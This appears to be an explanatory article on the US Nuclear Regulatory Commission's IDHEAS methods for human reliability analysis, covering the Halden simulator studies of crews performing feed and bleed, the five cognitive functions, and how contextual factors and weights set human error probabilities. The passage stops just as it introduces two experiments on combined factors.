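# IDHEAS: how the US nuclear regulator organizes human error data by cognitive function, and what that offers for evidence about AI failures

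## Why the nuclear regulator built a new method for human error

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of risk assessment that identifies the human actions on which safety depends and estimates how likely people are to fail at them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent much of the past two decades building a new family of HRA methods called IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. IDHEAS treats every failure as a failure of one of five kinds of mental or team work: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and interteam coordination. Its developers can therefore combine error rates from control rooms, cockpits and laboratories in a single database. People who study AI failures also work with scattered records that are hard to compare, so the method may interest them too.

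### One action in an accident sequence

In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water from the reactor passes through steam generators, which are heat exchangers that transfer heat to a second water circuit. Pumps must keep supplying the steam generators with water from that circuit, called feedwater. If all feedwater stops, the steam generators boil dry and the reactor loses its normal means of cooling. The operators can still cool it by starting the safety injection pumps, which push water into the reactor's own coolant circuit, and opening relief valves to let hot coolant out. Engineers call this "bleed and feed" or "feed and bleed". Operators perform both steps with switches in the main control room, but deciding in time to do so is harder.

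*Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, by Hunter, Pan and colleagues, uses starting feed and bleed as its first worked example for the NRC's own plant models. In the base case, the plant loses its outside power supply, the reactor shuts down, and the auxiliary feedwater system fails. The operators work through the reactor-trip procedures and into one for loss of heat removal. They watch feedwater flow and steam generator levels, and once the levels drop below a set limit, the procedure tells them to start feed and bleed at once. If they don't start it in time to prevent core damage, a human failure event has occurred. The event is defined by a specified action, a starting point and a criterion for success, and the definition doesn't include why the crew failed.

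A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models accident sequences by combining the probabilities of equipment failures and human failures. Feed and bleed appears on branches where the reactor has tripped, auxiliary feedwater has failed and nobody can restore main feedwater. To find how often such a branch ends in core damage, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure that follows. One of those factors is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that operators fail to perform the action in this context. The NRC's models use an HEP of 0.02 for feed and bleed at every pressurized-water reactor and in nearly every scenario. Hunter and colleagues reworked the base case with IDHEAS and got 0.004. Using that value would cut the branch's calculated core damage frequency to a fifth of what it was.

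Differences of this size can affect the regulator's decisions. The NRC uses PRA to judge how serious an inspection finding is, and its analysts have relied on a method called SPAR-H for the human part. According to Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra, in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, SPAR-H sometimes lacks the detail a case needs. The analyst must then choose between an option that is too optimistic and one that is too conservative, and the choice could change the regulatory decision.

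Measuring an error probability directly would require putting thousands of crews through the same task in the same conditions and dividing failures by attempts. If the true probability were 0.004, a thousand attempts would produce about four failures, and an observer who saw exactly four could conclude only that the probability lies between about 0.001 and 0.01 (a 95 percent confidence interval). Nobody has a thousand attempts, because total losses of feedwater are rare and the operators in the larger of the two simulator studies described below practised responding to one once every six years. Even a large set of records would not be enough by itself, because the attempts would come from different plants, with different instruments, procedures and concurrent faults. Pooling them means either assuming that those differences do not matter or correcting for them.

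### How the older methods assign a probability

HRA methods fill the gap with a starting probability and a set of corrections. One such method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published for the NRC in 1983. The analyst breaks an action into small steps, such as reading a gauge or picking one switch from a row of similar ones, looks up the probability of error for each step in a table, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the type of task.

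SPAR-H, published in 2005, is coarser and quicker. It sorts all human work into diagnosis, with a starting error probability of 0.01, and action, with 0.001. The analyst then rates eight conditions, including available time, stress, complexity and training, and multiplies the starting probability by a factor for each. Two conditions that each carry a factor of five raise the diagnosis probability from 0.01 to 0.25. The arithmetic is easy to check, but a reader cannot easily tell why the analyst rated complexity as high rather than moderate, and that rating may affect the result more than anything else.

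By the mid-2000s analysts had a dozen or so such methods to choose from, and the NRC did not prescribe one. By its own account, its guidance concentrated on what an analysis should cover and not on how to carry it out. On 8 November 2006 the Commission, the appointed members who head the agency, told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to work with NRC staff and outside parties to propose either a single model for the agency or guidance on which model to use in which circumstances. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) quotes this instruction from the staff requirements memorandum SRM-M061020. Two further directions followed, one on human reliability data and one on methods for particular applications. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) describes their shared objective as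 reducing the variation that appears when different analysts, or different methods, assess the same action.

### What the simulator studies found

To choose among methods, the agency needed to know how well they predicted how real crews would perform. The main test took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and the NRC published the results in 2014 in *The International HRA Empirical Study*. Fourteen licensed crews took part, using a full-scope simulator of a Westinghouse plant. Thirteen teams from regulators, industry and research institutes produced fourteen analyses, predicting how likely crews were to fail at each of fifteen defined events and why. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions reviewed them before seeing the crews' results.

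One of the two accident types was a total loss of feedwater, which the experimenters ran in an easy and a hard version. Simulator problems limited the usable records to ten crews. All ten started bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry in the easy version, but seven did not in the hard version. The action, procedures and crews were the same in both, so a method that considered only the type of task would have given both versions the same error probability.

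The difference was in the information the crews had. The procedure told them to start bleed and feed when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 percent. In the hard version, two of the three level indicators stuck a little above 12 percent while the real level sank to zero, so a crew reading the criterion literally would never have started bleed and feed. Meanwhile, the procedure had the crews lowering the pressure in the steam generators so that a condensate pump could supply them with water. The crews did not know that the pump was too weak to do this. They were also one operator short, because the experiment left out a position that the home plant would have filled.

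How each crew met or missed the deadline is more informative than the count. In one crew, the reactor operator noticed that the levels looked wrong and persuaded the shift supervisor to act when 3 percent of the level was left. Two more crews met the deadline more or less by accident, because their own handling of the plant had driven up the reactor pressure, which the procedure lists as a separate reason to start. Among the seven that missed it, three crews read the current values but never called up the trends. Two had the trends on display but were too absorbed in restoring feedwater to react to them. The other two suspected the indicators but continued with the condensate pump anyway, in one case because the supervisor did not share the operators' doubts.

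All seven started bleed and feed between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators had emptied, and before core damage. The experimenters had set a stricter deadline than a PRA normally would, and the scenario combined more faults than most PRA scenarios. The figure of seven in ten is good evidence that masked information can make a reliable action unreliable, but 0.7 is not a suitable value in a risk model for the probability of failing to cool the core.

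The analysts recognized that the hard version was difficult. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a Sandia National Laboratories paper that covers both simulator studies, reports that nearly all of their failure probabilities for it exceeded 0.1. Many were still too low. The assessors compared each prediction with a range that the crew results could support, and with seven failures in ten, the bottom of that range was about 0.44 (the 5th percentile, starting from the standard Jeffreys prior). For the difficult events in general, the NRC found that some analyses were too optimistic because they did not address diagnosis at all, while others identified the right difficulties in their written account but did not reflect them in the probability.

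The analysts erred in the other direction on the next event in the sequence, which was whether a crew that had already missed the first deadline would also miss a second, 25 minutes after the steam generators ran dry. None of the seven crews did, though one had only a minute to spare. As a group, the analysts had rated this second failure as more likely than the first. Many used a rule from THERP under which one failure either raises the chance of the next or leaves it unchanged. In the simulator, time helped the crews because once the steam generators were empty, the level trends became straight lines at different heights, which made a stuck indicator much easier to recognize.

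Context also mattered in the other accident type, a ruptured steam generator tube. In the basic version, one of fourteen crews was too slow to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator, but seven of fourteen were too slow when a steam line also broke and the radiation indications failed. Even without the highest and lowest estimates for each event, predictions differed by up to two orders of magnitude, compared with roughly one for the loss of feedwater.

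The Halden study mostly paired one team with one method, so it could not separate the analysts' effect on the results from the method's. To address such limitations, the NRC supported a smaller study at a US plant's simulator, with four crews and two or three analyst teams per method. The teams' probabilities for most events differed by a factor of roughly 10 to 30. They disagreed most, by about three orders of magnitude, on the easiest event, a tube rupture without complications. One cause was that two of the three teams applying the same combination of methods to that event gave no credit for the chance that a crew would notice and correct an early mistake. Two or three teams per method is a weak basis for ranking methods, as the Sandia paper acknowledges, but the study does show that the choice of method does not by itself determine the result.

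No method consistently outperformed the others in these results, so the NRC had little reason to choose one of them. None was reliably conservative either, which undercut the common practice of using a simple method such as SPAR-H for a quick first estimate that was assumed to be conservative. Methods that had analysts describe how a crew might go wrong were better at handling problems of assessment and decision, while methods based on rated conditions were better at handling the execution of an action. The NRC concluded that a hybrid should combine the richer descriptions with a more structured calculation, and it began developing one with the Electric Power Research Institute, the US industry's research body. Because of the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, the new method would also have to cover people working in severe conditions outside an intact control room.

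### The IDHEAS documents and their standing

The IDHEAS methods are based on NUREG-2114, a 2016 review of research on human cognition and the source of the five functions. (NUREG is the NRC's series of technical reports.) The first method was published as NUREG-2199, *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) for Nuclear Power Plant* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017). It covers trained control-room crews responding to disturbances inside a plant running at power, and its probabilities come from a structured panel of experts. It divides failure into fourteen modes, each with a decision tree (Liao, Groth and Adams, *Challenges in leveraging existing human performance data*).

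The NRC published its general methodology, IDHEAS-G, as NUREG-2198 in May 2021, although the 2017 method already cites it as a foundation. IDHEAS-G supplies the cognitive model and the parts that NRC staff can use to build methods for particular uses. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022), published as NUREG-2256, sets out the most important of these methods. IDHEAS-ECA replaced a 2020 version and also covers situations beyond the control room, including external hazards, shutdown periods and the use of portable emergency equipment that plants can bring in when installed systems fail.

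The evidence behind the method was the last part to reach its current published form. The database, IDHEAS-DATA, had already circulated as a draft and supplied numbers for IDHEAS-ECA when the NRC issued it on 27 January 2025 as Research Information Letter 2025-01, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025). On 25 July 2025, the NRC published a check of the database in Letter 2025-02, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025).

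These documents do not bind plant owners. According to the front matter of the NUREG reports, legal requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licenses and orders. The NRC states that a research information letter is not even regulatory guidance, though its offices may consider the contents when they decide whether to act. The method matters in practice because the NRC itself uses it. Chang expected IDHEAS-ECA to become the agency's primary tool for estimating HEPs in its risk-informed work, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has judged that IDHEAS-G and the methods derived from it satisfy the 2006 instruction.

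The most recent formal step appears to concern how one failure affects the next, a problem the analysts at Halden had struggled with. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) set out a draft procedure for it. In November 2025 the NRC opened that guidance to public comment through its *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), with comments due by 26 January 2026.

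## The five cognitive functions and the ways each can fail

The IDHEAS methods share one model of how people carry out complex work and how that work goes wrong. IDHEAS-G (Xing et al.) starts with basic mental capacities, such as attention and working memory, which support small processing steps. Several steps make up a function, such as detection, and a task may require several functions. The NRC files its error data under these functions, so the numbers it later derives depend on whether the divisions between functions make sense.

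### From mental capacities to tasks

IDHEAS-G calls the basic capacities "cognitive mechanisms", and each works reliably only within certain limits. Working memory, for example, holds information for immediate use. Xing and colleagues put its capacity at roughly 7 to 11 items, and in experiments people remembered a smaller share of the items when there were more than seven. Its contents also fade with time, and a second task can disrupt them. An operator who has to follow a dozen plant parameters from memory may therefore miss a change in one of them. Plotting the trends on a display reduces the load, but spreading the parameters over several panels increases it.

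A mental model is a person's knowledge of a system's parts and behavior. It comes from education, training and experience, and changes little during an event. The operator's picture of the current situation combines that knowledge with the latest readings, so it can change from minute to minute. Two operators with different mental models can draw different conclusions from the same readings.

A task fails if any function it needs fails, and a function fails because of errors in one or more of its steps. Overloading a capacity makes such errors more likely but not certain. Xing and colleagues attribute this chance element to random activity in the brain. Liao (2015), in *Insights from Pilot Testing of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, instead argues that the mechanisms are the same in everyone and that behavior varies because circumstances vary.

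Crews at Halden behaved differently when they faced the same stuck level indicators. Chance could explain this, but so could circumstances, because the crews also differed in their leadership and in how they had handled the plant up to that point, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. A risk analyst doesn't need to choose between them, since a model's probabilities can cover both chance and any circumstances the analyst has left out.

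### The steps of each function

Detection means noticing cues or gathering information. A person first needs an idea of what to look for (D1) and then has to find the right source (D2), perceive and recognize the information there (D3), check it (D4), and remember it, record it or pass it on (D5). An operator who has to log the water level in one steam generator every ten minutes may forget that a reading is due (D1), look at the indicator for the neighboring generator (D2), misread the number (D3), skip the second look that would have caught the mistake (D4), or write the number in the wrong row (D5). Xing and colleagues apply D1 even to alarms, because experienced operators' expectations about alarms guide what they notice.

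Understanding means using information to work out what is happening. People select the data they will rely on (U1), choose or adapt a mental model (U2), combine the two into an interpretation (U3), test and revise it (U4), and pass on the result (U5). An engineer diagnosing a vibrating pump while several other components malfunction has to decide which readings to trust, recall what usually causes such vibration, and see whether the readings fit those causes. In U4, the engineer looks for readings that do *not* fit and, if there are any, starts again.

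In decisionmaking, a person or team settles how to reach the decision and who takes part (DM1), sets the goals and criteria (DM2), gathers the relevant information (DM3), makes the choice (DM4), thinks through its consequences (DM5), and communicates it and gets it authorized (DM6). Someone deciding alone can skip DM1. In a control room, the command structure determines DM1 in advance, and the shift supervisor normally handles the rest with help from the crew. For example, a supervisor with one repair team and two failed pumps would have to rank the pumps by importance (DM2), check their condition (DM3), pick one (DM4), and consider what happens if the repair takes too long (DM5).

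Operators still have to do this work when they have procedures. When the cues match a procedure almost perfectly, they can follow it with little diagnosis. When there is a slight mismatch, they have to adapt the procedure, and in a new situation they have to work out a response from what they know of the plant.

Action execution ranges from turning a switch to work that lasts for days. Its steps are assessing the plan and the criteria for success (E1), developing or adapting the sequence of actions (E2), coordinating the people involved (E3), carrying out the sequence (E4), and checking and adjusting the result (E5). For a simple, routine action, E4 may be enough. A team setting up a portable pump during a flood would probably need all five. It would have to know what flow the pump must deliver, find a way around blocked routes, assign people to the hoses and the power supply, make the connections,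 and watch the flow and correct it.

The fifth function, interteam coordination, applies only to work between teams, such as a control-room crew and the operators it sends into the field. The teams establish lines of authority and communication (T1), manage information (T2), maintain a shared understanding of the situation (T3), allocate people and equipment (T4), plan joint work (T5), carry out decisions and commands (T6), and monitor and correct the work (T7). T4 has failed if two field teams arrive at different pumps expecting to use the same hose, while a disagreement about which pump has broken down is a T3 failure. IDHEAS covers communication within a single crew under the other four functions, most of which include a step for checking or passing on results.

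### One accident at three levels of detail

A ruptured steam generator tube lets radioactive reactor coolant leak into the second water circuit. The crew has to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it. Xing and colleagues point out that no single instrument indicates a rupture, so operators have to combine several readings, including water levels and radiation in the steam lines. While the plant is at power, automatic controls hold the water level steady and can hide the leak. The operators may then need to notice that feedwater flow and steam flow no longer match, or that more make-up water is flowing into the reactor circuit.

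IDHEAS-G describes a failure at three levels: the function, the step, and the observable behavior. For this accident, the table shows one possible failure of each function at all three levels.

| Function that fails | Step that fails | Observable failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | D3: perceiving and recognizing information | Nobody notices the radiation alarm on a steam line |
| Understanding | U4: testing and revising the interpretation | The crew settles on another cause and stops collecting data |
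| Decisionmaking | DM4: making the choice | The supervisor misinterprets the procedure and does not order isolation |
| Action execution | E4: carrying out the sequence | An operator skips a step and leaves a valve open |
| Interteam coordination | T3: maintaining a shared picture | The control room and a field operator have different steam generators in mind |

Xing and colleagues need more than one level because they want failure modes to meet four criteria. The set should be complete, and its modes should not overlap. Each mode should also be specific enough to reflect differences in context, and observable so that people can count it.

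The five function failures are complete and, at least by definition, do not overlap, but they are not very specific. For example, a task that depends on noticing an alarm and one that depends on reporting a reading correctly both need detection. An analyst who considers only the function would assign them the same probability of failure, even though different conditions make each task harder.

Step failures are more specific, but most of the steps take place in people's heads. A simulator instructor can see that a crew has stopped looking for data, but not that it has adopted the wrong mental model. IDHEAS-G therefore offers a reference list of just over sixty detailed failure modes for the first four functions, which developers can adapt for a particular use. For interteam coordination, Xing and colleagues stop at the seven steps because they consider these already observable and found too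 little research to support more detailed failure modes.

Chang and Xing (2016), in *The General Methodology of an Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*, give another reason for offering a choice in the level of detail. They think detail matters less for estimating a single probability accurately than for tracing how failure in one task affects the next, which may require knowing what kind of error occurred. Detail also has to match the available information, and analysts know much less about a plant still in design than about one in operation. They expect developers to split, merge or drop elements as needed.

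### Where the scheme comes from

Xing and colleagues credit the term "macrocognition" to Cacciabue and Hollnagel, who used it to distinguish the study of whole cognitive systems from that of individual processes such as perception and memory. The term refers to thinking in real work, where experienced people make complicated decisions quickly and mistakes can have serious consequences.

The decisionmaking steps draw most heavily on research into naturalistic decisionmaking, which examines how people use experience to decide in the field. Researchers who studied firefighters, pilots, soldiers and nuclear operators found that experienced people typically recognize a situation as similar to one they know, imagine carrying out the usual response, and adopt it if it seems good enough. If it does not, they modify it or try another. They rarely compare all the options to find the best one. The steps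 for understanding follow a similar account by Klein and colleagues, in which people fit data to a provisional explanation that also affects which data they consider relevant.

Describing control-room work by cognitive function makes sense because an investigator can rarely tell from a record which more basic capacity failed. An experiment can isolate one capacity, such as working memory, but a crew responding to an accident uses many at once. The functions are also closer to descriptions that people already use, such as monitoring a level or choosing a strategy. Xing and colleagues also argue that the functions can represent work in any field, which is necessary for combining data from aviation and nuclear power.

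NUREG-2114, the 2016 literature review behind the scheme, examines how people perform complex cognitive tasks, what makes them reliable, and what causes them to fail. It organizes much of this material around "proximate causes". Liao defines a proximate cause as the result of a failed mechanism and the basic contributor to the failure of a function. If an operator misreads a gauge because their attention lapses, the lapse is the failed mechanism and the misreading is the proximate cause. The function that fails is detection, because the crew lacks a correct reading.

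A footnote in IDHEAS-G equates proximate causes with the steps D1 to T7. This is confusing because a step is something a person does and a proximate cause is something that went wrong, but it makes sense if each proximate cause is the failure of one step.

For IDHEAS-G, Xing and colleagues extended the review to severe conditions, simultaneous events and work by several organizations. They included only mechanisms that researchers had studied well and found to be common, so the model is uneven. It has fourteen mechanisms for action execution and six for decisionmaking, where they acknowledge that the literature is less clear. For interteam coordination, they list six mechanisms but no capacity limits. Even for action execution, they say they do not adequately model physical skills, such as those involved in driving a forklift.

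### Fourteen failure modes or five

In the 2017 at-power method, Xing, Parry and colleagues use fourteen "crew failure modes", including not attending to a key alarm, dismissing critical data, misinterpreting a procedure and choosing an inappropriate strategy. One mode, failing to execute a response correctly, has separate decision trees for simple and complex tasks. At each branch of a tree, the analyst decides whether some feature of the context is unfavorable, and every path ends in a probability. The developers relied on expert estimates for these probabilities because there was too little real-world data.

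The modes belong to three phases: assessing the plant's status, planning a response, and executing it. Liao's table of the method as it stood in 2015 lists nine of the fourteen modes under status assessment. According to the table's notes, crews may also misread or skip a procedure step during planning or execution, and may miscommunicate data in any phase.

The mode "Data misleading or not available" describes the crew's information rather than something the crew does. In IDHEAS-G, unreliable information is mainly a context factor, although one detailed mode covers a crew's failure to recognize that an important cue is missing or misleading. The stuck level indicators at Halden would therefore be recorded differently under the two methods.

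Liao tried the fourteen modes on a tube rupture without complications, taken from the US simulator study. He assigned failure modes at six points in the crew's response and needed only four different modes: missing the key alarm, misreading or skipping a procedure step, checking critical data too rarely, and executing a response incorrectly. He assigned no mode for dismissing data or choosing the wrong strategy, which is plausible for a familiar accident with clear indications. But the analyst teams in that study disagreed most on this event, so it may be harder to analyze than it looks. The probabilities for the decision trees were not ready at the time, and Liao's trial could not show whether the modes led to better estimates.

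HRA has traditionally separated errors of omission, such as leaving a valve open, from errors of commission, such as closing the wrong one. Liao considers it a strength that IDHEAS deals with both through their cognitive causes. The same misunderstanding can lead a crew to do nothing or to do something harmful. But an analyst has to think of the harmful action before estimating its probability, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that IDHEAS-G has no systematic way to find such actions.

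IDHEAS-ECA has to cover much more than control-room work, and it uses only the five function failures. This simplifies the analyst's choice, and studies from different fields are easier to place under five broad headings than under sixty narrow ones. The method relies on context factors to distinguish an easy detection task from a hard one.

### Whether the functions can be separated

Teamwork has been the hardest part to classify. NUREG-2114 had five functions, including team coordination. The version of IDHEAS-G that Chang and Xing described in 2016 had four and included teamwork in each. The 2021 version restored a fifth function, limited to work between teams, although one of its tables still defines it as interaction both within and between teams.

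The consequences are visible in SACADA, the NRC's database of nuclear operators' performance in simulator training. Instructors use it to record errors under the same broad functions as IDHEAS-G, and Xing and colleagues could match most of its error types to their own failure modes. Errors in supervision, teamwork and communication were an exception, because they correspond to seven different steps across detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution. A reader therefore cannot tell which function failed from a record that lists only a communication error.

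The border between understanding and decisionmaking is also unclear. IDHEAS-G treats diagnosis as part of understanding. But to show that operators make real decisions while following procedures, Xing and colleagues use the example of "deciding what an uncontrolled rise in [steam generator] water level means", which is understanding by their own definitions.

It is harder to classify the two late Halden crews that had the level trends on display but did not react to them. An analyst could say that they missed a cue (a failure of detection), failed to revise their picture of the situation (understanding), or put the wrong goal first (decisionmaking). All three descriptions fit what happened.

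Such overlaps can affect the result because Chang and Xing calculate a task's probability of cognitive failure by adding the probabilities for its functions. If the same error could appear in the data for two functions, the sum may count it twice. A simple sum also doesn't represent how the functions affect each other. For example, a crew that has misunderstood the situation will look for the wrong information, so the failure of understanding produces a failure of detection.

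The at-power method assumes a stricter order. In Liao's description, a crew reaches each phase only after succeeding in the one before. The method does allow for crews that notice and correct their mistakes, but people can also succeed without completing the expected sequence. For example, two of the Halden crews met the deadline because reactor pressure was high, and they did not need to recognize that the level indicators were stuck.

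Assigning a failure mode to a phase can also be difficult. Liao's table puts "delay implementation" under planning and "critical data not checked with appropriate frequency" under status assessment. In the 2017 version by Xing, Parry and colleagues, both have codes beginning with E, apparently for execution. The developers seem to have changed their minds about which phase these behaviors belong to.

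IDHEAS-G does not require the cognitive functions to occur in a fixed order. In one of its examples, an emergency director decides that a symptom in the plant should be checked and sends a field operator to do it. The director performs D1 and D2, and the field operator performs D3 to D5, so two people in different places share one act of detection, which began with a decision. The director later develops a plan and asks the utility's management for approval. Management then goes through DM1 to DM6 itself, so one team's request for authorization contains another team's entire decision. The diagram of this example assigns steps from the first four functions to the people involved, but none of the teamwork steps (T1 to T7), even though the example is about teams working together.

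The IDHEAS functions can still be useful categories even if some errors fit more than one, provided that analysts working independently would file the same error under the same function. The Halden crews' errors suggest that analysts would often agree on how to classify a missed alarm or a wrongly operated valve, but would disagree more about a crew that saw the evidence and carried on.

### Explaining an error or naming it

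Saying that a crew's "understanding failed" adds little to saying that it misunderstood. The mechanisms are meant to explain why, and in some cases they do. For example, because working memory is limited, we can expect more errors when operators track many parameters. This suggests displaying the trends, a remedy that engineers can test. At Halden, a permanent display might have helped the three late crews that never called up the trends, but probably not the two that already had them in view. Those two crews had a problem with attention, and a better remedy might have been to give one operator no job other than watching the levels.

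Other entries on the list explain much less. One limit on attention is a "failure to focus attention at the expected signal", and one limit on executive control is "incorrect executive control". These restate the error in psychological terms, and analysts cannot measure them in advance the way they can count the parameters an operator has to remember.

The mechanisms also overlap more than the functions do. Attention, working memory and vigilance appear under both detection and action execution, and Xing and colleagues note that attention and vigilance are hard to separate. Because of this overlap, they do not use the failure of a mechanism as a failure mode. A distraction can impair both attention and working memory, and it may cause one operator to miss a reading and another to press the wrong button. An analyst who knows only that there was a distraction cannot tell which of these errors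 to expect.

Tables in the appendices of IDHEAS-G connect the mechanisms to context factors, such as poor lighting or fatigue. Xing and colleagues inferred these connections from the research literature and use them to justify which factors an analyst should consider. But the formula for the error probability calculates the probability of a failure mode directly from the context factors, with no term for attention or working memory.

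## How context changes the chance of error

Reading a valve label is harder in a corridor full of smoke than in a well-lit pump room. IDHEAS-ECA represents such differences with performance-influencing factors (PIFs), which are features of the situation, system, personnel or task that change the chance of error. Xing and colleagues list 20 PIFs in four groups.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Environment and situation | Accessibility and habitability of the work location; visibility; noise; cold, heat and humidity; resistance to physical movement |
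| System | Transparency of the system and its controls to personnel; human-system interface; equipment and tools |
| Personnel | Staffing; procedures and instructions; training; teamwork and organizational factors; work processes |
| Task | Information availability and reliability; scenario familiarity; task complexity; multitasking, interruption and distraction; mental fatigue; time pressure and stress; physical demands |

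The list is long because its developers wanted it to cover every factor in the HRA methods they reviewed, in the research literature and in records of nuclear events. Most of the factors will not matter in a given case, but the analyst has to give a reason for leaving any of them out.

### Attributes in place of ratings

SPAR-H has analysts rate broad conditions such as complexity, while IDHEAS-ECA breaks each factor into attributes, the specific ways that factor can make an error more likely. For example, "Key information is misleading" is an attribute of information availability and reliability. A reviewer can check whether this is true of a scenario, and it would plainly be true of the stuck level indicators at Halden.

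Attributes also make data easier to use. An experimenter can measure how often people make errors with and without a misleading instrument, but "high complexity" could mean something different in every study. For detection, one attribute of task complexity is the number of competing signals a person has to track. The error probability is 0.003 for fewer than seven signals, 0.01 for seven to eleven, 0.1 for eleven to twenty, and 0.3 above twenty. Two analysts who count the same number of signals should get the same value, except at eleven, which falls in both the 0.01 and 0.1 bands.

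Some attributes are less concrete. Information can be "moderately incomplete" (0.05) or "largely incomplete" (0.2), and analysts may disagree about which description fits. For attributes that vary by degree, the IDHEAS-ECA software lets the analyst choose a value from 1 to 10 and interpolates between reference points. The analyst is then rating a condition again, though a narrower one than "complexity".

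Some attributes also describe nearly the same circumstance. Conflicts in key information carry a probability of 0.05 under information reliability, while conflicting information carries 0.1 under task complexity. To avoid counting one difficulty twice, Xing and colleagues tell analysts to assess information, familiarity and complexity first, then skip any attribute of the other factors that describes the same difficulty. For instance, if a procedure offers several strategies, the analyst records this under complexity and does not also record that the procedure requires judgment. This advice doesn't prevent double counting of conflicting information, because both versions belong to factors that the analyst assesses first.

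Every attribute makes errors more likely. Each factor also has a "no impact" state, which applies unless conditions are bad enough to cause more errors. A hot, stuffy room has "no impact" if people are uncomfortable but make no more mistakes than usual. Favorable conditions can only remove or weaken these attributes, as when training on a rare accident makes it familiar.

Developers of other methods have also found it hard to give credit for good conditions. A developer of Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), a British method, said his team tried for a couple of years and found no consistent benefit. The team called this the "John Wayne effect", because a risk assessment can't assume that John Wayne will be on shift.

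### Three factors that set the starting probability

Three factors, scenario familiarity, information availability and reliability, and task complexity, set the base human error probability (HEP), which is the starting probability that a cognitive function will fail. If none of their attributes applies, the analyst uses the lowest HEP, which is 0.0001 for detection and action execution and 0.001 for the other three functions.

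A single attribute can raise these probabilities by orders of magnitude. Misleading key information raises the probability of failed understanding from 0.001 to 0.3. An extremely rare scenario that no plan or procedure covers, such as the Fukushima accident, raises the probability of failed action execution from 0.0001 to 0.35.

Not every base factor affects every function. Information reliability applies only to understanding and decisionmaking, which makes sense if detection means reading an instrument correctly. The Halden crews could read a stuck indicator correctly and still be misled by it. For interteam coordination, only task complexity sets the base HEP.

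When more than one base factor applies, the analyst treats them as independent chances of failure. Suppose key information is misleading (0.3) and the crew also has to relate four items to understand the situation (0.1). The probability of avoiding both failures is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the base HEP is 0.37.

According to Xing and colleagues, these three factors always need assessing because a person is always acting in some scenario. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, to examine whether the special treatment has a technical basis. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier methods and reports on interviews with eight developers and researchers. It found no other method that divides its factors this way. The interviewees accepted that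 some factors tend to matter more than others, but none thought any factor needed different mathematics.

An older method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), gives some support to the choice of base factors. It ranks 38 conditions by the strength of their effect, and unfamiliarity comes first. Three of the next four concern how well people can pick out or absorb information, and the other is time shortage, which IDHEAS handles in a separate calculation. The ranking suggests that familiarity and information are important, but it doesn't show that they should set a starting probability while training or fatigue only adjusts it. Baweja and colleagues concluded that this distinction needs more data.

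### Weights for the other seventeen

The remaining 17 factors change the base HEP through weights. A weight is the error rate with an attribute present divided by the error rate without it:

w = (error rate with the attribute) / (error rate without the attribute)

Poor lighting has a weight of 2 for detection. If people misread a gauge once in a thousand attempts in good light, the estimated rate in poor light is twice in a thousand.

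The same condition can have different weights for different functions. Loud noise has a weight of 1.7 for detection and 1.15 for the other functions. Cold matters most for delicate manual work, so extreme cold has a weight of 20 for someone connecting lines to a pump but only 2 for someone operating instruments.

Most of the weights come from studies that the NRC has mapped onto its factors, but some are placeholders. Xing and colleagues assign 1.1 when the literature describes a harmful effect without measuring it, and 1.2 when researchers have measured performance in a way that can't be converted into error rates. A weight of 1.1 therefore means that the condition probably does some harm, not that studies found a 10 percent rise in errors.

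Using a ratio assumes that a condition has the same proportional effect on easy and hard tasks. This can't be true when the base HEP is already high. Heavy smoke has a weight of 5 for detection, which would turn a base HEP of 0.3 into 1.5, and a probability can't exceed 1.

### Adding the effects or multiplying them

When several weighted attributes are present, IDHEAS adds the amount by which each weight exceeds 1. The base HEP is then multiplied by

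1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (wₙ − 1)

For someone reading a gauge in poor light (weight 2) and loud noise (weight 1.7), the combined multiplier is 1 + (2 − 1) + (1.7 − 1) = 2.7. Multiplying the weights would give 3.4. With two weights, the multiplicative result is always larger by (w₁ − 1)(w₂ − 1), which is 0.7 here.

This difference is small for weak effects but grows quickly for strong ones. Three weights of 5 combine to 13 by addition and 125 by multiplication. The two SPAR-H conditions that together raise the probability of a diagnosis error to 0.25 would raise it to only 0.09 under the IDHEAS rule.

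Most of the older methods multiply the effects of contextual factors on the chance of error. A review by Baweja and colleagues found this in SPAR-H, HEART, NARA and the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM). The review treats the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM) as an exception because experts rate a task on each factor and add the weighted ratings. But SLIM then converts the total into the logarithm of the error probability. Since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying values, SLIM is closer to the other methods than the review suggests.

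The developers gave little justification for multiplying. Most said they had followed convention, which goes back to THERP. Some also liked that multiplying gives higher, and so more cautious, error probabilities. Several cared less about the exact number than about identifying the conditions that made an action difficult.

### Two experiments on combined factors

Testing the rules requires measuring error rates with neither factor, with each factor alone, and with both. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, the draft of the database by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, has 27 tables, one of which is for results on combined factors. Xing and colleagues had not independently verified the draft figures below.

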